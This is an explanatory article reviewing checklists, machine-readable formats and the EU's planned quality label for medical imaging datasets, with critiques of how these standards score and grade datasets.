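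BEAMRAD also offers a rough test of whether guidelines improve documentation. Organisers of imaging competitions have had reporting guidelines, called BIAS, since 2018, whereas nothing similar existed for ECG data. Galanty and colleagues found no significant difference in how much information the two kinds of dataset came with. That is discouraging, but the comparison isn't fair because the ECG datasets came from PhysioNet, whose editors check submissions. Those checks may have made up for the lack of guidelines. More direct evidence comes from a study they cite, which found that 76% of the competitions registered with one large imaging society between 2021 and 2023 did not adequately report their labelling instructions, even though BIAS explicitly requires a link to them.

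Muthu and Shalen (2026), who work at the company Princeton Medical Systems, propose in *VIDS* that software should check datasets. VIDS, released in April 2026, is a standard layout for imaging datasets, with fixed folders, file names and fields for who labelled each image, when and with which tool. A program tests a dataset against 21 rules. Muthu and Shalen also graded four well-known datasets on 22 dimensions, giving half a point for information that was present but unstructured. CheXpert scored 20%, the lung-scan collection LIDC-IDRI 27%, the Medical Segmentation Decathlon 30% and the brain-tumour collection BraTS 39%. The average was 29% overall and 8% for provenance.

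These datasets lost points for not following a standard that did not exist when their curators released them. Thirteen of the 22 dimensions concern file layout and format, and one of these is a marker file that identifies the dataset as following such a standard. Another dimension calls for outlines around parts of the image, which CheXpert's task doesn't need. A dataset built to the VIDS specification scores 100% more or less by definition.

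The four datasets also average only 18% on the other nine dimensions, which cover provenance, labelling quality and data splits, so the file layout only partly explains the low average. But even the provenance score mostly measures whether software can find the information. LIDC-IDRI's curators described their labelling process in a paper, and a researcher who reads it will learn more than the score suggests.

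Muthu and Shalen write that VIDS enforces "that quality is documented, not that quality is good". Their own example suggests that a dataset can pass with quite thin documentation. They converted 100 LIDC-IDRI scans to the VIDS format, and the result passed all 21 rules. The original curators had removed the individual radiologists' names, so the annotator field lists only a panel of four readers per scan. That entry is accurate, but it doesn't show who drew which outline. Any label with an annotator's number and the name of a tool would also pass.

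The converted files do include a measure of how closely the radiologists' outlines agreed. Their average Dice score was 0.78, where 0 means two outlines don't overlap and 1 means they are identical. If two models both score around 0.78 on these scans, a small difference between them is weak evidence that one is better.

A third checklist, TRAM-AI, appeared in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in October 2026. *New Checklist Finds Public Imaging Datasets Often Unusable* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a panel of 33 experts rated 16 draft items and kept 14 that at least 75% of them considered both critical and feasible. In a trial on ten public datasets, nine used a trusted repository, nine had removed patients' identities and nine recorded which images belonged to which patient. Only three supplied a standard key for dividing the data into training and test sets, and only one offered an automatic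 way to check that the download was intact.

Yesil's headline calls such datasets "often unusable", which seems too strong. A researcher who has the patient identifiers can make a data split without a key, and can usually tell when a file won't open. A missing key matters a lot for a benchmark, though, because every team needs the same split. The feasibility requirement also removed one item from the list, so a dataset can satisfy all 14 items and still lack something the experts thought critical but too hard to provide.

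BEAMRAD, VIDS and TRAM-AI apply criteria that the curators had not seen when they made the datasets. Low scores on a new checklist are therefore weak evidence that the datasets are bad, though they are a good way to show that the checklist covers something new.

### Documentation that software can read

Most documentation is a web page, a paper or a PDF, which a person has to read. Machine-readable documentation puts each fact in a named field, so a researcher could search thousands of datasets for specific criteria, such as chest X-rays from at least 1,000 patients with labels from two or more radiologists. For example, Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files, columns and licence in a structured text file that search engines can index and training software can use to load the data.

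Bottomly, Suciu and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Data Manifest*, tried to reduce the work of filling in such fields. They reviewed four documentation templates, including Healthsheet and the original datasheet, and merged the questions into 100 fields. Staff from a network of American cancer centres then rated 83 of these. The team kept a field if it averaged at least 4 out of 5 among either the clinicians and laboratory scientists, who mostly produce data, or the data managers and analysts, who mostly use it. That left 54 of the rated fields, plus the 17 general ones that staff did not rate.

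Only 27 fields passed with both groups. One of the largest disagreements was over whether to record how often labellers disagreed. The data managers and analysts considered this relevant, but the clinicians and laboratory scientists scored it below 3. Bottomly and colleagues suggest that people who interpret medical images may see disagreement as commonplace. With 23 respondents, the results are imprecise, but they would help to explain why so many datasets lack this information, since the people best placed to record it may not think it worth recording.

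Software can fill in part of a manifest using the structured information that two large American repositories already hold about their datasets. It can also check the data files. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (Nikolov, Amorim and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks for the Bridge2AI programme. One compares each file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, before and after a transfer. If the file has changed, the checksum will almost certainly be different. Other checks look for missing patient numbers, impossible dates and images that won't open.

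None of these checks can confirm that a well-formed answer is true. A program can confirm that the field for the side of the body contains "left", but someone has to look at the image to know whether that is correct. Nikolov and colleagues note that this field is often wrong on X-rays and may need a person to review it.

### The European label

The European Union has put a quality label for health datasets into law. Its European Health Data Space regulation, adopted in 2025, lets researchers and companies apply to use health data from hospitals, registries and other holders. National health data access bodies decide on the applications and publish a machine-readable catalogue that describes every available dataset, including its source, scope and conditions of access.

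Any holder may add a "data quality and utility label" to a dataset in this system. A label is compulsory if the holder collected and processed the data with EU or national public funding. In countries where the state pays for most health care, that could cover a large share of hospital data, depending on how authorities interpret the rule. The label has six parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
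| Documentation | Metadata, data dictionary, format, standards and source |
| Technical quality | Completeness, uniqueness, accuracy, validity, timeliness and consistency |
| Quality management | How mature the holder's processes are, including audits and checks for bias |
| Coverage | Period, population, representativeness, and how long people typically stay in the data |
| Access | Delays in adding data to the dataset and in supplying them to users |
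| Modifications | Merging with other data, additions and links |

Documentation is only one of the label's six elements, so the label combines the approaches of Healthsheet and METRIC. It is less well suited to benchmarks, because the law does not mention how the labels that models learn from were produced, or whether a dataset has a fixed task and split. A benchmark curator could describe these under documentation, but the law doesn't require it.

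The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the label's design and technical specifications. Under the regulation as adopted, most of the rules on reusing health data for research, including the duty to carry a label, start to apply in March 2029.

The EU-funded project QUANTUM is designing the label. According to CORDIS's *Quality, Utility and Maturity Measured*, a report on the project's first 18 months, QUANTUM got stakeholders to agree on dimensions, metrics and thresholds, partly through the Delphi method that STANDING Together also used. Agreed thresholds would improve on METRIC. The project tried a first version of the label in a small pilot, then began a larger pilot with a revised version. In February 2026 it added *Landscape analysis towards data quality and utility labelling*, a study of how European institutions currently assess their data.

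According to CORDIS, the label is difficult to design because it has to work for medical records, scans, tissue samples, clinical trials and smartwatch readings, yet be simple enough for institutions with little technical capacity. It also has to combine the data's quality and likely usefulness with the maturity of the organisation that holds them. A well-run hospital could score well on maturity while holding a poor dataset.

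### The AI Act's requirements for data

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for high-risk systems, which include most AI in medical devices that need outside approval. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Becker and colleagues add that developers must document the quality of their data. These duties fall on the company that provides the finished system, not on the curator of a public dataset it may have used.

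The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the date it would start applying to AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest, so a manufacturer should check the text in force before relying on either date.

The Commission has to take the AI Act's data requirements into account when it designs the label. But a label can't show that a dataset meets those requirements, because they depend on what a company intends to sell. A registry of adults could have an excellent label and still be the wrong data for a device that treats children.

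### One grade for many uses

The Health Data Space regulation has the same problem in its definitions, which the legal researcher Wilińska quotes in a set of slides. It defines data quality as how suitable data are for their intended use, and the label as "a graphic diagram, including a scale". The holder labels the data before most users have applied for them, so it cannot know all the uses.

Suppose two datasets receive marks out of ten on three dimensions:

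| Dataset | Label accuracy | Timeliness | Coverage of children | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

B has the higher average. A hospital that treats only adults would prefer A, because it can ignore the last dimension, and A averages 8.5 on the other two against B's 6. A children's hospital should reject A whatever its average. Raising A's other two marks to 10 would bring its average up to 7, level with B, without adding any children to the dataset.

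Changing the weights would make the score more useful to one hospital but misleading for the other. It would be better to publish the score for each dimension separately and let users set minimums for the dimensions that matter to them. This is roughly what METRIC's designers intended, and the European label could do the same if the Commission keeps its six parts visible. A single overall letter or colour would be easier to read, but it would average the dimensions again. *From Medical Records to AI-Ready Datasets* sorts datasets into grades that start with "not ready" and "exploratory only". Such grades can work when one team is preparing data for one project, because the team knows how the data will be used.

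Grading probably does encourage form-filling. Holders apply the European label to their own data, and an access body has to investigate only if it has reason to think a label is inaccurate, then revoke the label if the dataset falls short. A hospital that needs the label therefore has a reason to report the most flattering figure it can defend, and the table above shows how easily completeness can reach 100%. The term "completeness" also allows some choice, because machine-learning researchers use it for the share of values present, while Wang and Strong meant the breadth, depth and scope of the information.

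The label also has advantages over a voluntary checklist. Under the regulation, authorities must refer to the label's specifications when they set conditions for related EU funding, which gives institutions a reason to budget for the work. Unlike a misleading datasheet on a website, a false label can also be revoked.

Two changes would make manipulation harder. Holders could report completeness before and after removing patients, and the number removed. Access bodies could check labels at random, without waiting for a complaint. If a fifth of all labels were seriously wrong, a random check of 30 would find about six of those on average, and would find none only about once in 800 checks.
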